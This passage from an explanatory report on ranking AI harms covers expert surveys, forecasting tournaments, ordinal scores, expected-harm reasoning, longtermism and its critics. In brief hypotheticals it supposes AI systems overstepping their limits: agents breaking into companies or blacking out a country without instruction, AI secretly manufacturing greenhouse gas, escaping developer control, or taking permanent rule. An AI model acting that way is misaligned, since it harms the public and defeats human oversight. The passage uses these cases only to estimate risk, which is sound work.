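Error rates can mislead even when they are accurate. Suppose the supplier correctly reports that the algorithm catches 90 per cent of fraud and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of honest claimants. If 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are committing fraud, it will flag 900 of them and 4,950 honest people, so about 85 per cent of the people it flags are innocent.

Severity is also hard to judge from incident records. According to research that Vei and colleagues cite, editors of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently because they have incomplete information.

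### Causal models of speculative harms

For a harm with no recorded cases, the assessor can list the steps that would lead to it, estimate the chance of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply those chances together. The result is very sensitive to her estimates. If a blackout requires five steps and she thinks the chance of each is between 30 and 70 per cent, the chance of a blackout ranges from 0.2 to 17 per cent.

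The method can also give an answer that is too low. It leaves out any route to a blackout that nobody has thought of. People may also forget that the steps are related. A very capable and badly supervised agent that manages the first step is more likely to manage the others.

Writing out the steps is still useful because other people can then criticise them. An essay in Breakthrough Journal by two sceptics of extinction forecasts criticises the steps in a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The study ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly manufacture enough potent greenhouse gas to cause extinction. The two sceptics ask why a system that could take over industry to make gas couldn't also make warheads. Their objection shows that the study makes inconsistent assumptions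 about what AI could do, though it doesn't show which conclusion is wrong.

### The 2026 Delphi study

Experts can also estimate a probability directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to do this for present and speculative harms on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

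The study's 24 categories of risk came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database whose compilers gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They sorted these into seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

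The repository is a good way to check a list for large gaps. However, a risk can appear there often because people often write about it, even if it is unlikely.

The experts completed three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them took part in all three. Each expert rated only the categories she said she knew about. For each one, she spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The full scale covers ten types of harm, including these three:

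| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
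| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

The researchers then calculated a mean severity for each risk. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert gives the five severity levels 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of her points. Multiplying each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its share and adding the results gives a mean of 2.55. This mean mixes severity with likelihood, because an expert who thinks a harm would be terrible but probably won't happen puts most of her points on "negligible".

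These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
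| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception and weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five were still above 10 per cent. Three of these are in the table (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation), and the other two are environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). None of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

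The experts considered AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable. They thought developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the most responsibility for reducing the risks. They considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors.

The 18 risk categories overlap, so it would be a mistake to combine their probabilities as if they were independent. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. If the risks were independent and each had a probability of 10 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and warn readers not to infer a high one.

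### Comparing discrimination with dangerous capabilities

Saeri and colleagues give exact figures only for the top five risks and plot the rest. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups are outside the top five, so neither has a mean above 3.44. The experts' written comments help explain how these two risks compare with dangerous capabilities.

One specialist in discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe, which gives a mean of 3.3. The panel's mean for dangerous capabilities is only 0.19 higher, even though the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent.

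The gap between the mean severities looks small because each level adds one point, but the financial losses rise at least a hundredfold from "substantial" to "severe" and again from "severe" to "catastrophic". If every outcome were a financial loss at the bottom of its level, the specialist's answer would imply an expected loss of about $31 million (0.7 × $1 million + 0.3 × $100 million). A 21.5 per cent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $21.5 billion, about 700 times as much.

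But not everyone who rated discrimination agreed with the specialist. Another rater thought it would be extremely hard to keep losses from biased decisions below $20 billion a year. That is $100 billion over five years, which counts as a catastrophe on this scale.

An expert on unequal performance complained that the survey didn't make clear what to compare AI with. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. The expert asked whether to compare the resulting deaths with those expected under a more accurate blood test, even if those patients' insurance might not pay for it. The fraud algorithm raises the same problem, since caseworkers also make mistakes.

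### What the study's probabilities mean

On this scale, a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are both catastrophes, as if each death were worth $100,000. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* explains that experts had to use the highest level if several types of harm were possible. An expert who expects AI-assisted fraud to cost $100 billion and kill almost nobody should therefore rate it catastrophic.

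Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because some risks already do more damage than that in a year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

The study by Saeri and colleagues doesn't show that experts see 18 separate ways for AI to kill a million people. Separate probabilities for a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion would have been more useful to an assessor. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the types of harm at each level may not be equivalent. However, they also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The frameworks they cite are dam guidelines that mainly cover deaths in a flood, so they don't automatically apply to a financial loss spread over the whole world.

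The probabilities are also means, which a few high estimates can raise a lot. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 90 per cent, the mean is 9.9 per cent but the median is 1 per cent. This matters here because the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The 95 per cent intervals show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group could be from the truth.

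The panel was narrow in some ways. It was 68 per cent male, and of the 211 experts who gave a region, 167 were from North America or Europe, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Claimants who had spent years contesting an algorithm's decisions would not have qualified on that basis, whatever standpoint they had reached. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may also be more worried than other experts.

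Experts rated only their own specialities, so different people judged different risks. As many as 163 rated some categories, but only 34 rated environmental harm, one of the five that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigation. Specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, and Saeri and colleagues can't tell how much this affected how the risks ranked.

All the experts answered one question about the whole list, choosing up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, about twice the 12.5 per cent that each risk would get if everyone chose three at random. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth, though it was only 20th by severity. Non-specialists may have read a lot about people becoming dependent on chatbots, or they may have cared about a kind of damage that the ten types of harm don't capture well. An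 assessor would rank the risks differently depending on which question she used.

The comparison between the two scenarios is less reliable than it appears from the figures. The survey described "pragmatic mitigations" in one sentence, so each expert could imagine a different set of policies. The experts also answered eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. One of them wrote that AI tools weren't yet advanced enough to create their own goals, and might answer differently now.

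### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters have given much lower figures for a stricter definition of catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. The median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01 per cent among superforecasters and 0.35 per cent among experts, which is the range Saeri and colleagues give.

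A catastrophe that kills 800 million people must be less likely than one that kills a million or costs $100 billion, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But the difference in definitions doesn't explain why the superforecasters' figure was 35 times lower than the experts' in the same tournament. A panel of superforecasters would probably have given lower numbers in the Delphi study, though how much lower is unknown.

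Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, within a factor of ten. However, the platform question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. It provides some support for the panel's judgement about financial losses but almost none for its judgement about a million deaths.

Superforecasters have a better claim than most people to be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. But that claim rests mainly on questions about politics and economics that were settled within a year or two. Their record on AI is worse. In the tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to be cautious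 about the 0.01 per cent figure, although someone can underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about catastrophes.

### Ranges and evidence quality

An assessor can avoid false precision by giving a range for each likelihood and stating separately how good the evidence is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly reports its confidence in a finding separately from the likelihood of an outcome. The ranges below are invented.

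| Harm and period | Likelihood | Evidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm wrongly stops at least 2,000 payments (1 year) | 90–99% | Random audit, appeals | High |
| AI agents break into another company without instruction (1 year) | 50–95% | A few documented cases | Moderate |
| AI agents black out the country without instruction (5 years) | 0.01–3% | Causal model, expert opinion | Low |

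The quality column shows the regulator how much to expect the range to change. Nobody should also use it to lower the likelihood, because the range already accounts for this uncertainty, and poor evidence about a blackout could mean that the true probability is higher than the experts think. The assessor should also state the source of each range, since one based on 34 experts' opinions can look as scientific as one based on 1,000 audited files.

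### Ordinal scores and AI Harmonics

People can sometimes agree that one outcome is worse than another without agreeing on how much worse. Vei and colleagues designed AI Harmonics, a framework for ranking AI harms, for such cases. It needs only ordinal data, in which severity levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Annotators sort recorded incidents into these levels, and the framework calculates how each type of harm is distributed across them.

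The framework's score adapts the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. Vei and colleagues check this score against the Criticality Index, a simpler measure from cyber risk, and report that on ordinal data each is a linear transformation of the other. The calculation below applies the Criticality Index to three invented harms from the benefits system, each with ten recorded incidents.

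| Harm | Mild | Serious | Grave | At least serious | Grave | Average of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed payment | 6 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Wrongful prosecution | 1 | 4 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Leaked personal data | 7 | 0 | 3 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Wrongful prosecution scores higher than delayed payment at both thresholds, so its typical incident is worse whatever numbers anyone assigns to "serious" and "grave", as long as they keep the order of severity. The assessor didn't have to invent a number for the harm of a prosecution to reach this conclusion.

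Delayed payments and leaked data are harder to rank. Delays are more often at least serious, but leaks are more often grave. The average ranks leaks higher only because it treats the step from mild to serious as equal to the step from serious to grave. If the first step were three times as large as the second, delays would rank higher. An ordinal score can therefore rest on the same kind of hidden assumption as the mean severity in the Delphi study, and the assessor should check whether the same harm more often reaches each severity threshold before relying on the average.

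Vei and colleagues applied their framework to incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, another public register. They found that political and physical harms were the most concentrated, meaning that their incidents were spread most unevenly across the levels of severity, and recommended dealing with these first. But the score is based only on recorded incidents and doesn't correct for under-reporting. It also doesn't estimate how many incidents there will be next year, and it can't rank speculative harms because they have no recorded incidents.

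### The dispute over numerical probabilities of extinction

Some critics think nobody should put a number on the risk of human extinction from AI. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, calls this risk "completely unquantifiable". When employees of AI companies put it at 10 per cent or more, he argues, they are guessing about what might happen after years of further development, and the percentage only makes the guess look mathematical. He still thinks many of these people are sincere and that it would be unwise to ignore them completely.

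There is a good case for his view. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but if a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. People also use the same figure for different events, such as the death of every human or a permanent loss of control, and they repeat it without the doubts of the person who guessed it. The *Breakthrough Journal* essay adds that concentrating on extinction takes attention from catastrophes that would kill hundreds of millions of people but leave survivors.

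Defenders of numerical estimates reply that a regulator who refuses to give one still has to decide how to spend her budget. In the earlier example, the fraud algorithm had an expected harm of 2,800 people, and the catastrophe would affect 5 million. Their expected harms are equal if the likelihood of the catastrophe is 2,800 divided by 5 million, or about 1 in 1,800. If the regulator ranks by expected harm and chooses the audit, she is acting as if the likelihood were lower than that. Describing the likelihood in words doesn't avoid the problem, because one official may use "unlikely" for 1 in 10 and another for 1 in 10,000. The same reasoning applies to extinction, though far more people would be affected and the break-even likelihood would be far lower.

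Leaving out the number doesn't make the decision neutral, as the reply says. But that doesn't show that any particular estimate is trustworthy, and the regulator's choice may not reflect what she believes about likelihood. She may have chosen the audit because the law requires it, or because nobody has told her how to make the catastrophe less likely.

The assessor also needs to judge only whether the likelihood is above or below 1 in 1,800, which is easier than estimating an exact probability. If the experts' estimates all fall on one side of that threshold, their disagreement doesn't affect the ranking. If the estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, she should tell the regulator that the evidence is too uncertain to rank the two programmes.

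## Ranking by expected harm and counting future people

The best-known way to rank harms is by expected harm, which combines each harm's likelihood and severity. If the assessor counts only people alive today, either present or speculative harms can rank first, depending on the figures. If she also counts everyone who might ever live, a tiny chance of human extinction can outrank every wrongful arrest and stopped payment in the world.

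### How the rule works

Suppose a harm has n possible outcomes, and outcome i has likelihood pᵢ and severity sᵢ. Its expected harm is

E = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

The regulator funds programmes, so she should compare how much each one reduces E for the same cost. In the earlier example, the expected harm was 2,800 people for the fraud algorithm and 5,000 for the catastrophe, if the catastrophe's likelihood was one in a thousand. Suppose an audit would prevent half of the algorithm's expected harm (1,400 people), and preparations costing the same would prevent a tenth of the catastrophe's (500 people). The audit then comes first, even though the catastrophe has the larger expected harm.

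The rule ranks programmes consistently. Every programme gets a single number, so the audit can't rank above the blackout plan, the blackout plan above a privacy campaign, and the privacy campaign above the audit. The rule also counts everyone equally, since a given injury adds the same amount to E whether the victim is a minister or a benefit claimant. And it lets the regulator compare unlike harms, provided she can express them in one unit, such as years of healthy life. To use a single unit, somebody has to decide how many missed rent payments are as bad as a death.

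Another argument for ranking by expected harm is that luck evens out over many decisions. A regulator who funds hundreds of unrelated programmes will probably prevent more harm in total by ranking them this way than by following any other rule. This argument doesn't apply to extinction, which can happen only once.

### The argument from future people

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) applied this reasoning to the whole future of humanity. Bostrom estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies has ten trillion stars and that each could support about 10 billion people. On these figures, each second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Even so, he concluded that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the total, while extinction loses all of it.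 By his calculation, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument doesn't depend on people settling other galaxies. Even if only 10,000 trillion people are still to come, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

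Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, give the most careful version of the argument. Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Strong longtermism says that effects on the far future, meaning more than about a century from now, are the most important feature of our actions today. The argument has four main premises:

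1. The future could contain an enormous number of people. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and each century has 10 billion lives, 100 trillion people are still to come. Settling space or creating conscious AI could make the number far larger.
2. People's welfare counts equally whenever they live. If extinction prevents happy lives, that is a loss, even though the people in question never exist.
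3. Some actions today change the chance that the world enters a state that will last for a very long time. Extinction is one such state, and permanent rule by an AI system, or by a dictator who uses one, is another.
4. The value of an uncertain option is its expected value.

Greaves and MacAskill compare ways of spending $100. Their benchmark for helping people soon is insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. For AI, they assume that the chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction is 0.1 per cent this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would cut that chance by a hundredth, an absolute reduction of 1 in 100,000. The table shows the lives saved, or their equivalent in value, per $100 under three estimates of the number of future people.

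| Spending | 100 trillion people | 1 million trillion | 1 trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Reducing risks from AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest population estimate, only AI safety spending beats bednets. It also has the weakest evidence, because Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard quantitative evidence on how well it works. The asteroid figures, which rest on telescope surveys, fall furthest short of bednets.

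Counting future people would drastically change the regulator's ranking. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a programme that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 36 billion would have an expected benefit of about 2,800 lives. It would therefore rank above an audit that prevented all 2,800 wrongly stopped payments. Her national blackout would not move up in the same way, because the country would recover and later generations would still be born. Longtermism gives extra weight only to harms with very long-lasting effects, so it also ranks some speculative harms far above others.

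### Possible people and discounting

Philosophers disagree about the second premise. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction kills everyone alive, which is terrible, but people who never exist have lost nothing. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover need not leave the future uninhabited. A misaligned system might populate it with AI workers, or a dictator with human followers, and how well they lived would matter on most views. The argument then depends less on the value of creating people, but the version with AI workers also assumes that they would be conscious, which nobody knows how to test.

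Others accept that future people matter but give their welfare less weight the later they live, which economists call pure time preference. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now. Even an endless future at today's level of welfare would count only as much as about one century without discounting. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. They reject it, as nearly all moral philosophers do, because it's hard to see why a person's date of birth should make her suffering matter less. Economists are more divided. In a survey of discounting specialists, 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

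Discounting for uncertainty is much less controversial. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year, there is about a 37 per cent chance that anyone will be alive in 1,000 years. The assessor should multiply a benefit to people living then by 0.37, just as she would for any other benefit that may never arrive. The formula is the same as for pure time preference, but the reason is different. If she learned that people would certainly be alive in 1,000 years, she would drop the discount for uncertainty, while someone with a pure time preference would still care less about them.

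### Thorstad's model

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, showed how much the discount for uncertainty can do by itself. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, grants all the moral assumptions above and starts with a simple model that he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and in each century humanity has the same probability, r, of going extinct. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

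v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth only four centuries like this one.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

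fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 2 per cent risk adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 50v. The gain in both cases is 0.5v, or half the value of one century. On this model, a high risk of extinction also means that the future being saved will probably be short, although people who think extinction is likely usually treat its likelihood as a reason to give it priority.

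Greaves and MacAskill describe $1 billion of AI spending that cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000. If r is 20 per cent and a century has 10 billion lives, the gain is still 5 centuries × 10 billion ÷ 100,000, or 500,000 lives. That is 0.05 lives for each $100, twice as many as bednets save. But it is only one two-thousandth of the smallest AI figure in their table, and a moderate change in any of the assumptions would put bednets first.

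The gap comes from the expected length of humanity's future in each calculation. If the risk is constant, it can be only about 1 in 10,000 per century for the expected future to last 10,000 centuries. Greaves and MacAskill's minimum for AI risk is ten times higher. To get their numbers, they need some chance that the risk will fall a long way and stay low.

### If the danger passes

Many people who worry about extinction expect the risk to fall. They think humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when it has dangerous technology but hasn't yet learned to control it. Thorstad adds this to the model by assuming that the risk stays at 20 per cent for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops permanently to a lower level. The table shows the gain from a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk.

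| Risk per century afterwards | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The gain stays near the 0.1v of the simple model unless the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 per cent daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first should put everything into surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

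Thorstad argues that the usual reasons for expecting a safe future are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would cut the risk a hundredfold or more. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad replies that most of the risk comes from new technology rather than consumption, and that governments tend to underfund measures whose benefits the whole world shares. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth could presumably reach a colony on Mars.

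He leaves out one reason, that a well-designed superintelligence might itself manage every later risk. This is the most important omission for an AI risk assessment. If AI is both the main danger and what could end it, the dangerous period might last only decades. But someone who relies on this argument has to believe that the system would keep humanity safe for thousands of centuries.

But she doesn't have to be confident of it. Suppose she gives a 99 per cent chance to the simple model, where the cut is worth 0.1v, and a 1 per cent chance to the bottom-left cell of the table, where it is worth 160v. The average is 1.7v, or 17 times what the simple model gives. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on an effective altruism forum, makes a similar point about constant risks. The economist Nicholas Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks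 this is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent are equally credible, humanity's expected future is 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000, because the lower risk accounts for most of the total.

Thorstad's result therefore refutes the idea that a high risk of extinction automatically gives its prevention astronomical value, but someone who thinks lasting safety is possible can still accept longtermism. His later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024), argues that correcting three common errors brings the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates. One error is to treat a cut in risk over humanity's entire future as a cut in risk this century. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the average risk must be below about two in a million per century.

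### Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

A 1 per cent chance can dominate the calculation above, and so can a far smaller one if the future population is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a million trillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, so the rule recommends it, even though it will almost certainly save no one and the thousand will die. Philosophers call this feature fanaticism. A fanatical rule gives up a guaranteed benefit, however good, for a chance of a better one, however small, if the better one is good enough.

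Ignoring very small probabilities, the obvious solution, creates problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas show why in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, using a sequence of gambles. The first saves a thousand lives for certain. Each later gamble is 1 per cent less likely to succeed than the one before, but saves ten times as many lives if it does. Every trade from one gamble to the next looks excellent, yet after about 2,750 trades the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion.

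Someone who accepts every trade and ends up preferring the last gamble to the first is reckless, in their terms. Someone who stops at some point is timid, because she would then refuse any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny loss of probability. The only alternative is to hold that each gamble is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which abandons the consistency that made the rule attractive.

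Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) describes another problem with rejecting fanaticism. Someone who rejects it may find that her choice depends on how well people fared in a distant civilisation she can't affect, such as the ancient Indus Valley. She may even refuse a gamble because historians haven't yet discovered how those people fared, while knowing that she would prefer the gamble whatever they discovered. Russell is unconvinced, and argues in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) that the general principles behind Wilkinson's argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas also conflict with fanaticism, and that every consistent view in this area is very strange.

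The assessor can do her job without resolving this, because many decisions about AI involve probabilities of a size that people already act on. Greaves and MacAskill point out that cyclists wear helmets against a risk of about one in a million for a 35-mile ride. They think $1 billion could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A donor who gives $10,000 towards that sum would cut it by only one in ten billion, and they concede that fanaticism is a more serious worry there. Petra Kosonen goes further and argues that longtermism survives "even if we discount small probabilities", in the words of a forum *Summary* of her work.

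The regulator has no reason to call her ranking fanatical if it depends on a likelihood of 1 in 1,800. But if it depends on a likelihood of 1 in 36 billion, she should say so in her report, because no evidence she could collect would distinguish that figure from zero.

### Not knowing the long-run effects

Even a well-meant programme will have effects that nobody can foresee. A trivial decision, such as when to go shopping, can change who meets whom and therefore who is born centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill argue that this kind of ignorance does not weaken the argument, because nobody has reason to think that shopping on Tuesday is better for the distant future than shopping on Wednesday, so the unknown effects cancel out.

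Ignorance is a bigger problem when there are reasons to expect an action to help and reasons to expect it to do harm. Safety research may stop an AI system from escaping its developer's control, but it may also make the system reliable enough to sell, which brings in money for a more powerful one. Thorstad gives the example of a device that can push an asteroid away from Earth but can also push one towards it. Ord fears that this makes the device more dangerous than the asteroids. The good and bad effects don't cancel out just because nobody can add them up.

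Greaves and MacAskill consider a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and would never have thought of promoting science. They reply that a decision-maker can only use the considerations she knows of, and that it would be too pessimistic to assume safety work is as likely to do harm as good. That seems right for narrow measures such as testing whether a model can be shut down, but less convincing for broad ones such as founding a safety-minded AI company, which also adds a competitor to the race. Greaves and MacAskill list cluelessness about long-run effects among the weakest points in their case, along with fanaticism and the estimates of what the spending achieves.

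Even if all these premises hold, it doesn't follow that the regulator must act on the ranking. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high and the sacrifices comparatively small, people ought to choose one of the best options available. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects this step from what is best to what one ought to do. A benefits agency still owes claimants a lawful decision even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill also accept some limits, and say that the long-term good wouldn't justify an atrocity.

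### The stake of people alive now

An assessor who rejects every argument about distant generations may still rank the risk of an AI catastrophe first, because it could kill people alive today. The regulator's break-even likelihood of 1 in 1,800 was calculated without counting future people.

The case for spending on AI extinction risk may not depend on counting future people. Spending $1 billion on bednets would save about 250,000 lives. Suppose the same money would avert one in a hundred AI catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, and that each would kill all 8 billion people now alive. The AI spending would then save as many present lives in expectation as bednets if the likelihood of such a catastrophe were about 0.3 per cent. At the cautious figure of 0.1 per cent, it would save fewer, so the case does depend on future people. But the median estimate in a survey of 352 AI researchers,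 which Greaves and MacAskill cite, was 5 per cent. At that likelihood, the AI spending would save 4 million present lives in expectation, 16 times as many as bednets.

This comparison still depends on the one-in-a-hundred assumption, which has little evidence behind it. It also depends on timing, since a catastrophe in 90 years would kill few of the people alive now. Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months is entirely about people already living, and that would be true even if he were badly wrong about the date.

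Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2003. If only existing people count, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. He put this loss in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Speed also matters more on this view. If advanced technology could cure ageing, a delay would mean that some people alive today die before they can benefit. A total utilitarian can accept that delay, but someone who counts only existing people has to weigh those deaths from old age against the risk of killing everyone.

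### The critique by Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attack the ideas behind this ranking in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of technological utopia, and that they descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. For example, the biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that this ideology motivates the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that the race harms marginalised people while its supporters present it as beneficial or safe.

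The history of these ideas may explain why they appeal to wealthy technologists, and why early writers on existential risk took certain dangers seriously. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, the eugenicists' fear that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would make such pressures irrelevant. But this history doesn't show that any premise is false. Many people who have never heard of transhumanism think a child born in 2200 matters as much as one born today, and the validity of Thorstad's formula doesn't depend on who derived it.

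Other parts of the critique do bear on the argument itself. Gebru and Torres contend that people who feared extinction founded or funded the companies now racing to build dangerous systems. If they are right, this suggests that attempts to improve the far future can backfire, which bears on the third premise and should lower the assumed benefit of $1 billion of spending. They also object that a system meant to do anything can't be tested properly, because engineers need a defined purpose to test it against. An assessor can accept this objection whatever she thinks of longtermism, and it supports the safety researchers' fear of such systems.

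Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to humanity's potential for "desirable future development", so somebody has to decide what is desirable. A small group that imagines a future of digital minds spread across the galaxy may count an ordinary, lasting life on Earth as a catastrophe, and many of the people it claims to protect would disagree. Counting only extinction and the permanent subjection of humanity avoids most of this problem, though fewer outcomes then qualify as existential catastrophes.

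Torres has also drawn attention to Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive. If his facts are right, this follows from the rule of expected harm. The rule gives each person's own welfare the same weight, but it also counts the benefits they bring to others, and people with money and education can often bring more. An assessor who objects that this is unfair to the person in the poor country needs a principle that the rule doesn't contain.

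## Ranking by severity, fairness and precaution

People who think it unfair to save the person in the rich country first can choose among several other principles. Human-rights standards rank harms by severity. Some philosophers give extra weight to people who are badly off, and others refuse to let small benefits to many people outweigh a grave loss to one. Environmental treaties call for action before the evidence is complete. All these principles depart from ranking by expected harm, but they put different harms first.

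### Severity in the UN Guiding Principles

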